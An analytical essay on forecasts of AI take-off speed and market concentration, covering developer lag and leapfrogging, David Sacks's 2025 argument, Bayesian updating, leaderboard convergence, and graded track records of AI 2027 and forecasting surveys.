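No public ranking includes the models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and says that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Its dataset lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, for example, as "unreleased", with no ECI score.

The public got a model about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. Staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April for selected partners. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates its ECI at 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of about that level, to the public on 9 June. The February version of Mythos Preview may not have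 been the same as the one Anthropic later described, so the true delay may have been shorter.

Private use lengthens the true lag only if the leader keeps its models back for longer than the follower does:

true lag = public lag + leader's private time − follower's private time

If the public lag is four months, but the leader waits three and a half months before releasing its model and the follower waits one, the true lag is six and a half months. The essay on Chinese models suggests that American companies' longer safety testing alone could add about a month. Nobody outside the companies knows these waiting times well enough to correct the published figures.

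It is even harder to tell which developer leads than how far the followers lag, because release delays of a few weeks can reverse the order at the top. OpenAI had probably almost finished GPT-6.2 Astra when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and Anthropic may already have had something better. The five-point lead on the ECI on 9 November may never have existed between the two companies' best internal models.

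## Do similar models and frequent changes of leader refute fast take-off?

In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that forecasts of a fast take-off had already proved wrong. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the argument in full and endorsed it in *David Sacks is correct*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Cowen liked GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the more extreme forecasts, and he found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing".

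The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who forecast a "rapid take-off" expected the leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a superintelligence.
2. The leading models have similar benchmark scores instead.
3. Developers keep overtaking one another, which "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off.
4. Models are becoming more specialised, and no single model is becoming all-knowing.
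5. The forecasts were therefore wrong.

Sacks also quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected many models of similar ability to produce a balance of power between groups of people and their AIs. Sacks counted five American companies competing at the frontier but didn't make clear which five, as Lichtenberg (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*.

Sacks included a caveat in the post: "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." He added that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. But if things could still change, the evidence from August 2025 supports only the claim that no company had broken away yet. To conclude that the forecasts were wrong, Sacks must also assume that the breakaway should already have happened.

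### What forecasters expected before AI could do research

Sacks described a rapid take-off "to AGI", but most of the forecasters placed the rapid phase after human-level AI. Good started from a machine that already surpassed people, and Bostrom's acceleration begins when the system does most of the work of improving itself. Until then, progress depends on researchers and chips, which several companies have in large numbers.

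*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, came out four months before Sacks's post and gives dates, so its forecasts are easy to compare with what happened. In its scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals in late 2025.

| Date in the scenario | How much AI speeds up OpenBrain's software progress | Position of its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | | 3–9 months behind |
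| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Several match or beat OpenBrain's public model, Agent-0. The main Chinese company is about six months behind OpenBrain's best. |
| Late 2026 | About 2 times | They seem to be catching up until OpenBrain releases a cheaper model. |
| July 2027 | At least 10 times | Other American companies get close to what OpenBrain had in January. |
| August 2027 | 25 times | China, using a stolen model, is two months behind, with a speed-up of 10 times. |

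So rivals catch up with the leader's public model even in a scenario where one company gets far ahead. One of the models that match Agent-0 in early 2026 is open-weight. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that their forecast for 2025 and 2026 relied heavily on extending straight trend lines, because they expected AI's effect on AI research to start compounding only in 2027. The developments Sacks described in August 2025 don't contradict that forecast.

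The scenario still gave the leader too large a lead. The real leaders have mostly been weeks apart, and the scenario's team now expects a closer race. This error concerns market concentration and doesn't test the forecast of take-off speed. The last row of the table shows why the two need separate tests. China's two-month lag is shorter than any in the earlier rows, but at speed-ups of 10 to 25 times, it equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary software progress.

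The evidence counts more strongly against Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario in which a small team overtakes everyone else through private insights. He also expected no thriving trade in skills among specialised AIs before the runaway, so specialised models count somewhat against that view.

Similar models and frequent changes of leader are much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, in which specialisation helps to start the take-off. OpenBrain's Agent-1 is good at many things and exceptional at AI research, but it still can't beat a video game it has never played. A model that is best at coding and mediocre at conversation could start a software intelligence explosion. Models in 2025 were also only partly specialised. According to *AI #129*, a newsletter from that August, the experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was also the company's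 best at competitive programming.

### What critics replied

Zvi Mowshowitz, a prolific commentator on AI, responded more to the general mood in Washington that month than to Sacks's individual points. In *GPT-5*, he mainly objects that people were treating ordinary business as evidence against human-level AI. Companies were cutting costs and competing for customers, but they would do that whether or not much more capable AI was close.

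Mowshowitz also argued that public models are a poor guide to what developers can build. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company could have made another giant model but didn't have the chips to serve it to everyone who wanted it, so it designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Competitors have similar customers and chip shortages, which pushes their public models towards the same level. A company might also prefer not to release a model that was exceptional at coding and research, because rivals would use it too.

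The possibility of a hidden lead is a good reason to distrust public rankings, but it also lets people defend a forecast whatever the rankings show. A hidden lead becomes evidence only when information about the hidden models becomes public, such as the date when staff first used them.

A month later Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the notion of imminent human-level AI had been "effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Mowshowitz, 2025) objects that such critics often rule out human-level AI only for a very short period, then make policy as if it were decades away. This dispute is about when take-off starts, and a late start would leave its speed just as uncertain.

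The Axios article *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* notes that Google came to dominate internet search when the industry already seemed well established. Axios used this to show that early leaders can fall, but the example also shows that a market with several strong competitors can end up with one dominant firm.

Srinivasan's balance of power is open to a different objection. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons when only America had them. He argues that the country that gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use its advantage at once, and a country that expects to come second has a strong incentive to act before that happens. If America were three months ahead, China might consider attacking American data centres. The objection depends on three months being long enough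 to turn better AI into power over a rival, and nobody knows whether it is. If it is, two closely matched developers could make the situation more dangerous.

### Leapfrogging shows a short lag at any speed

The claim that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off can be tested with a little algebra. Suppose two developers both improve by v points a month, and the follower is L months behind. Each releases a model every P months, and the follower's releases fall halfway between the leader's. When the follower releases a model at time t, the model's score is v × (t − L). The leader's latest public model is P/2 months old by then, so its score is v × (t − P/2). The follower takes first place whenever

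L < P/2

How often the lead changes does not depend on the speed of progress, v. If both companies release a model every four months, a follower that is one month behind takes the lead with every release, while one that is three months behind never does. If progress were 14 points a year on the ECI, the follower that is one month behind would overtake by 1.2 points each time. If progress were four times as fast, it would overtake just as often, but by 4.7 points.

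Leapfrogging is therefore good evidence that public models are close together in time, but it doesn't show how fast they are improving. It would stop if only the leader sped up, or if the leader stopped releasing its best models. But if both companies speed up together, the lag needn't grow, and they could keep overtaking each other throughout a fast take-off. So Sacks's third step holds only if one company takes off alone.

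### How far the odds should move

Evidence favours one forecast over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. By Bayes' rule, a person should multiply the odds between two forecasts by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

Suppose the probability of leapfrogging in the years before AI can do AI research is 0.9 under a gradual take-off. Under a fast take-off that starts later, it might be slightly lower, at 0.7, because a company expecting an explosion might hoard chips or keep its models private. Under a forecast in which one company breaks away early, it is only 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, as is the table's 0.3 for a forecast like *AI 2027*, in which one company is already months ahead. Each row of the table starts from even odds between that row's forecast and a gradual take-off.

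| Forecast | Probability it gave to leapfrogging | Its chance before | Its chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off that starts later | 0.7 | 50% | 44% |
| The same, with one company already months ahead | 0.3 | 50% | 25% |
| Early breakaway by one company | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

In the first row, the odds fall from 1:1 to 7:9, which should hardly change anyone's mind. In the last row, they fall to 1:9, and someone who believed in an early breakaway should mostly give up that belief.

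Most people hold a mixture of these views. If someone gives 50% to a gradual take-off, 40% to a fast one that starts later and 10% to an early breakaway, leapfrogging lowers their total for fast take-off from 50% to 39%. If they instead give 10% to the later fast take-off and 40% to the early breakaway, the total falls to 20%. So how much Sacks's evidence should lower someone's confidence in fast take-off depends heavily on how early they expected it to start.

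Once two developers are known to be close, both forecasts predict that they will keep swapping places. The 17 changes at the top of the ECI up to the summer of 2026 therefore amount to roughly one observation, that the lag was short throughout. It would be a mistake to multiply by 7/9 for each change, which would cut a 50% chance to 1.4%.

### Why rivals converge

Developers copy methods, hire one another's staff and buy chips from the same suppliers. Competition can bring them together as well. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model AI development as a contest in which each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and maths. Its payoff is

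payoff = Σ wₖ × (average probability of beating a rival on skill k) − cost of investment

where wₖ is the weight of skill k in the ranking. The probability of winning depends on the difference in skill, so what a developer gains from better coding depends on how good its rivals are at it.

If all the developers turn money into skills in the same way, the model has an equilibrium in which they all build the same thing. Large enough differences make them specialise. In an example with two developers and two skills, each developer is four times as productive as its rival at one skill. Each puts all its investment into its own speciality, because the last unit spent there adds 1/18 to its payoff, before costs, while a first unit spent on the other skill would add only 1/36.

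In the model, developers reach the same level only if returns diminish. Each further unit of investment in a skill then adds less, so a developer that is behind can have more room to improve. Once the leader's gains are small, a follower that closes half the gap with each release goes from 100 points behind to 50, then 25, then 12.5.

Fast-take-off forecasters dispute this assumption for the period after AI takes over research. In the contest model, a better AI model never makes its developer better at research. If it did, the leader's returns could rise as it pulled ahead. The contest model plausibly explains why developers converge while people do most of the research, but it can't show that they will stay close afterwards.

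The data come mainly from LM Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the time.

| Measure | Change from July 2024 to September 2026 |
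|---|---|
| Leader's gap to the 10th-ranked model | Down 53% |
| Leader's gap to the 20th-ranked model | Down 61% |
| Leader's gap to the 50th-ranked model | Down 66% |
| Developers within 100 points of the leader | 2.4 times as many |
| Developers within 200 points of the leader | 1.4 times as many |

Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For each additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained an additional 4.8 points in that category. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. It was strongest among weaker models, so it explains why many models are close behind the leader better than it explains the competition for first place.

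Overall scores converged, but the models did not become interchangeable. Raman and colleagues subtracted each developer's general strength and each category's difficulty, then examined what remained. Google's and Meta's models were relatively good at creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak at coding and maths, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different cluster. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in every quarter. Coin flips would be expected to produce fewer than one such streak among the 104, though successive quarters aren't independent, because the same model can remain a developer's best for months.

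Sacks was right that developers have distinct strengths, but their specialisation increased at first and later declined. Raman and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that leaderboards caused any of this.

### Ceilings and shared targets

Some of the convergence may come from the tests. Voters can reward a better answer only if they notice it is better. Writing about fast chat models, Mowshowitz similarly argues that many everyday questions have a correct answer, and that once models reliably find it, extra intelligence makes little visible difference. Two models could then get nearly equal votes even if one were far better at research.

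Benchmarks with fixed questions have a stricter limit, because no model can score above 100%. The ECI formula shows how much of a capability gap this limit can hide. Suppose one model has a capability of 165 and another 175. At 14 points a year, that gap is worth more than eight months of progress. The table gives their expected scores on two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark difficulty | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
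|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 170 | 27% | 73% | 46 percentage points |

A test can also fail to separate models because it has no questions of intermediate difficulty. The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad had five problems that leading AIs could solve and a sixth that was extremely hard. *AI #129* reports Epoch AI's view that this made the contest uninformative, since every AI solved the five and missed the sixth. The scores couldn't show differences in ability between those two levels.

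Developers' scores can also converge more than their models' abilities do when they all train for the same well-known tests. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with scores close to those of its own o4-mini on the usual benchmarks. The blogger nostalgebraist, an early user, thought it had little more than the narrow skills those benchmarks require and was far worse than the best models of the day at almost everything else. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, gpt-oss scored 11%, against 18% for DeepSeek's older V3.

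The way a company runs a model can change its test score by more than the gap between two developers' models. On a 2025 maths exam, gpt-oss scored about 93% when OpenAI or several start-ups ran it, but 80% on Microsoft's and Amazon's services. Microsoft's service had ignored the setting that controls how long the model reasons.

Ceilings can't explain all of the similarity, though, because the leaders are also close together on the ECI, which gives more weight to hard tests when it compares strong models. Shared targets could still affect that index, because it relies on the same public benchmarks.

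### The case that convergence still counts

The best argument for a plural outcome comes from coding agents, where a runaway lead should appear first because they do more than any other product to speed up AI research. Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding agents, and according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, its Mythos model then broke records on software development tests. OpenAI still stayed close behind, and many users considered its GPT-5.5 as good as the Claude model then on sale. If a lead in coding agents compounded quickly, OpenAI should have fallen further behind.

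This evidence is stronger than anything Sacks had in 2025, because AI now does much more of the research. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies software progress two to three times as fast as before. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that pace around the start of 2027, with its American rivals roughly six months behind. In November 2026, however, Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were about level.

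A forecast that AI-driven research will let one company pull ahead of the rest must therefore give leapfrogging a lower probability now than it did in 2025. If that probability is 0.4, and a forecast in which several companies accelerate together gives 0.9, then observing leapfrogging shifts even odds between the two forecasts to 31% for the first and 69% for the second. Unreleased models make the comparison less certain, but both companies have them.

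How close rivals are at the start also matters if take-off is fast, because each month of lag then means a much wider capability gap. A rival one month behind would have a far better chance of going through take-off alongside the leader than one six months behind.

Having more followers also makes it more likely that at least one keeps up during take-off. If each independently has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two followers and 83% with five. The true figures would be closer together, because a chip shortage or a government order could stop several followers at once. Still, Raman and colleagues found 2.4 times as many developers within 100 points of the leader as in 2024. They also calculated that the effective number of developers sharing OpenRouter's traffic grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, so the newcomers were attracting some customers.

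Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, goes further, arguing that training large models gives no company a durable advantage because most of the training data is public and DeepSeek built its models with published techniques. Grogan concludes that, as a technical claim, the idea that AI will end in one large proprietary model has failed. But the argument rests partly on a report that DeepSeek's R1 cost under $6 million to train, and Mowshowitz lists that figure among the reasons people overestimated the model. Open-weight models are also still months behind the leaders.

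Grogan's argument is strongest for the methods that companies used up to 2025, which rivals could read about or infer from a released model. An AI that does research inside one company could find methods that nobody publishes. If leading developers also began keeping their best systems for their own use, this evidence for a plural outcome would quickly become outdated.

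## How accurate have forecasts of take-off been so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of take-off yet, because it has not happened. People can score forecasts about the years before take-off, which cover benchmark results, company revenue, AI's effect on research speed, and the leader's distance from its rivals. Forecasters have done fairly well on benchmarks but much worse on how much AI speeds up research, which matters more for take-off.

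### Grading *AI 2027*

The most detailed grading so far is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which Lifland and Kokotajlo assess *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write. They give each result as a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast as in the scenario.

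One of the scenario's forecasts was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the multiplier is about 0.2 if scores rise steadily.

Across all the quantitative forecasts, Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%. The 65% figure depends on how the forecasts are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every forecast equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider computing power a less useful sign of progress than capability, so they averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%.

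The choice matters because they use the multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. The scenario was published in April 2025, and its take-off runs from the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing 21 and 33 by the multiplier gives the adjusted start and end, in months after publication.

| Basis | Pace | Take-off starts | Take-off ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
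| Lowest average by category | 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 | 21 months |
| Headline figure, February 2026 | 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 | 18 months |
| July 2026 revision | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 | 16 months |
| Median of individual forecasts | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 | 14 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in chips and staff to slow down, which moved the 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

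In August the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and put actual progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Part of the improvement may have come from no longer counting the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the missed SWE-bench forecast.

The scenario's financial forecasts varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the scenario had forecast valuations of that size in June. By the autumn of 2026, the revenue forecast was far too low. The scenario gave $38 billion for the largest AI company that September, compared with about $65 billion at Anthropic (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

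The worst grade, 17%, was for AI's uplift to software research. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate of the starting level, in early 2025, was too high. The project wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of starting estimate can matter. Suppose forecasters think uplift is 1.2 and expect it to reach 1.5 within a year, but later decide that it rose from 1.05 to 1.25. Uplift then grew by 0.2 instead of 0.3, which is 67% of the predicted pace. If growth is measured from the original estimate of 1.2, it is only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted pace.

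A plotting error changed another grade. The scenario's published graph of the length of tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability showed the wrong curve. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as that curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model behind the scenario. The second comparison is a better test of the model, though readers in 2025 had only the graph.

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose which forecasts to count, which baseline to use and how to average the results. Reassuringly, Lifland and Kokotajlo published their spreadsheet and chose an average that made their record look worse. Todd calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but his assessment is only partly independent because he relies on the group's own figure of 70–90% for the overall pace.

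### From too fast to too slow

The team moved its forecasts later during 2025, when progress was slower than in the scenario. By April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues were moving them earlier again. In August Lifland was still glad to have put his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, when the older model gave December 2028. Three months later he thought a SAR, which is a higher bar, would probably arrive in 2027.

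The clearest miss was on uplift. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model, the most aggressive of the August forecasts, gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up that METR's figures implied by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August uplift had the lowest grade of any quantity related to AI research.

Events correctly given a 4% probability still happen one time in 25, so one miss does not prove the model wrong. The model also may not have missed. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.3, in which case AI would account for a factor of about 1.24. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted parts of the METR assessment.

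But if 1.7 is right, the error is serious for forecasts of take-off. The model used the most recent data available and forecast less than three months ahead. The error was in the effect of AI on AI research, the part of the model that determines how fast take-off goes.

### The 2025 forecasting survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) is a larger survey, in which 421 people made predictions for 2025 between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced its o3 model halfway through the survey period, and the starting scores in the table include it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median predictions with the results.

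| Question | Start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
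| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench and too low on the rest. The revenue forecast was the least accurate. Respondents started from an outdated figure; the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting point.

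The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. This half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but was about equally accurate. Those who expected a later date did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most other forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred. Todd finds that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an important open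 problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, mainly because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. Todd had assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

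An earlier error concerned software efficiency, which is a direct input to take-off models. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson each built a large model of AI progress, and both were close on spending and the price of computing. But according to Scott Alexander, in a review that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they expected software efficiency to improve by 30% a year, and it improved by 200%. At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than eight months instead of more than two and a half years. Cotra relied mainly on a study of an easy image-recognition task, where researchers had already found most of the simple improvements, and she had said that she trusted her efficiency estimate least.

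### The olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted to bet on their disagreement about take-off but struggled to find a question that would resolve soon. They chose to bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano had separately given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did.

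Both Yudkowsky and Christiano had expected AI to fail, but Yudkowsky had given success twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally should therefore now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. That is probably too large an update, as Christiano acknowledged, because neither of them had thought about the question for long.

Before the result, Christiano wrote that losing might raise his probability of a hard take-off, one with a sudden jump, from 30% to 50%, which slightly more than doubles the odds. He thought a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on who puts in the engineering effort than on smooth growth in scale.

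But he also gave reasons why the bet would settle little. Few people had worked on automated mathematics, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and the result could not test his claim that progress is gradual in crowded fields. Mathematics also mattered too little to the economy to test whether companies would invest heavily before take-off.

The contest was a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team. The five problems that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. A Google system had already solved a problem rated 40 the year before. The medal therefore depended partly on an unusually easy set of five problems, and the main new result was that the models could write five complete proofs without a mistake.

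### Few forecasts of concentration

Few forecasts of market concentration can be scored, and most of those are about how far followers trail the leader. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues made one of the few numerical forecasts, giving OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months in late 2025. In the February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. The 65% figure does not include this error, and a faster or slower pace would not explain it.

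The scenario also predicted that China's main company would be about six months behind the best American models in 2026. The August regrading calls this "basically right", but two copies of it give different measurements. The AI Futures Project copy gives a lag of about seven months. In the other copy, Lifland and colleagues give four months and argue that the true gap is probably larger. The scenario's forecast that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 seems to have been wrong.

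*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series, forecast that open models would fade as leading companies kept their methods secret. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades eight of the series' main predictions and calls this one the clearest miss. The forecast was partly right about the direction. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, but a gap of that size still leaves open models competitive.

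The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Two of the hits are about market concentration. The report predicted that no competitor would seriously reduce Nvidia's share of the chip market, and that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests.

These forecasts are too few to show whether anyone is good at forecasting concentration. Forecasters overestimated how far the leaders would get ahead of both rivals and open models. But all these forecasts cover a period when people did most of the research, so they can't show whether a leader would pull away during take-off.

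### Why a good record may not carry over

Before take-off, almost anyone can forecast well by extending a trend line. People who expect a fast take-off and people who expect a slow one can extend the same trend, and the survey suggests that their forecasts are nearly the same. Epoch AI points out that Lifland and Erdil disagree largely about what benchmark scores mean for real work. More accurate forecasts of the scores would not settle that disagreement.

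Forecasters correctly expected AI to pass the human expert baseline in 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of tasks that METR designed to measure the automation of AI research. Companies still needed their researchers afterward. The tasks are short, separate and easy to grade, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments at once.

Take-off speed also depends on quantities that have little effect until AI does most of the research. Two forecasters can agree on how fast software improves today but disagree about the returns to research effort, and so about whether progress will accelerate or slow down at that point. Until then, their track records would be equally good.

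The pace multiplier has the same weakness. Progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as predicted, but stretching a one-year take-off to 18 months for that reason assumes that whatever slowed progress would slow take-off by the same proportion. Slower growth in computing power might have that effect, but a mistaken estimate of uplift in early 2025 would not.

People who disagree about take-off speed have also struggled to find a question that would settle their disagreement in time. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was unlikely to double over four years before the end of the world, and Christiano was willing to bet that it would. But Christiano could hardly lose the bet until the end was close, and he called paying out only then "kind of unsatisfying".

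Forecasts of when take-off starts will be easier to check, though some are very wide. In August Lifland and colleagues published ranges for when an AC will arrive, with a 10% chance that it comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. Kokotajlo's range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. An AC in 2035 would count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but would fit Lifland's, as would almost any date in the next four decades.

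## What would a fair test of these forecasts require?

If AI progress sped up sharply in 2027 and then levelled off, people who expect a fast take-off and people who expect a slow one could both claim to have been right. To prevent this, forecasters would have to agree on the questions, and on who decides the answers, before anyone knows how take-off goes. The table gives five requirements of a fair test and the failure each prevents.

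| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Milestones fixed in advance | People redefine "human-level" or "take-off" afterwards to fit what happened. |
| Separate scores for speed and concentration | A close race counts as evidence against a fast take-off, or a good forecast of one hides a bad forecast of the other. |
| Questions on which rival views give different probabilities | Both sides forecast well, and nobody learns which to believe. |
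| An independent judge | Forecasters grade themselves, and developers grade their own models. |
| Measures without a ceiling | Scores bunch near the maximum, so a growing lead looks like convergence and faster progress looks like a slowdown. |

### Questions that everyone reads the same way

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the survey had asked experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of that progress.

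The chance of rapid progress can differ from the chance that a panel will report it, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%, and expects the panel to recognise it 90% of the time if it happens and to report it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. That expert should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. At least one respondent admitted answering the wrong question. The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. People in 2030 may disagree about which description fits, and nobody can score a forecast without an agreed result.

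The AC, the SAR and TED-AI have the same problem, because probably no company will face the exact choice that defines an AC or a SAR, and nobody can test an AI on every cognitive task. A survey could ask each forecaster when TED-AI will arrive and when the panel will announce it. Only the announcement date can be scored, but the arrival date shows what the forecaster believes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition of the start of an intelligence explosion still needs work.

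### Choosing informative questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a method for finding questions whose answers would change people's minds. They asked 24 people, mostly AI experts, which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates of that chance.

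Nine of the 13 new questions in the final comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular questions from forecasting websites. New questions with answers due by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the popular ones. For example, a question about revenue from deep learning scored about 12 times as high as a popular one about machines matching human intelligence. However, the sample of eight forecasters was very small, and the questions concerned extinction, not take-off speed. The method also takes a lot of work.

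The same calculation works for take-off. In the table, someone initially thinks a fast take-off is 50% likely. The probabilities are illustrative, and the last column shows the average change in belief, weighted by how likely each answer is.

| Event | Chance if take-off is fast | Chance if it is slow | Belief in fast take-off if it happens | Belief if it doesn't | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
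| Developers keep overtaking one another | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% | 10 points |
| Progress keeps accelerating without extra chips | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 30 points |
| Superintelligence arrives within three months | 2% | 0% | 100% | 49% | 1 point |

Superintelligence within three months would settle the argument, but it is so unlikely that we learn almost nothing by asking about it. Leapfrogging is also a weak test because people on both sides expect it.

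Opponents are well placed to find better questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. In a similar project on take-off, Kokotajlo and Erdil could each propose questions. Both would give a probability for each question before the organisers accepted it, and the organisers would drop any question on which the two nearly agreed.

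### Who decides, and on what scale

The judge must be free to disagree with whoever supplies the data. METR has shown some of this independence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In November, METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed its early warning threshold. A test with higher stakes would need at least two judges, because experts can interpret the same evidence differently.

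For questions that will have no answer for decades, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a paper co-written by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, proposes reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting other forecasters' judgments. This gives them quick feedback and makes them think about views they don't hold. But it can't expose an error that everyone shares, and AI forecasters have shared several.

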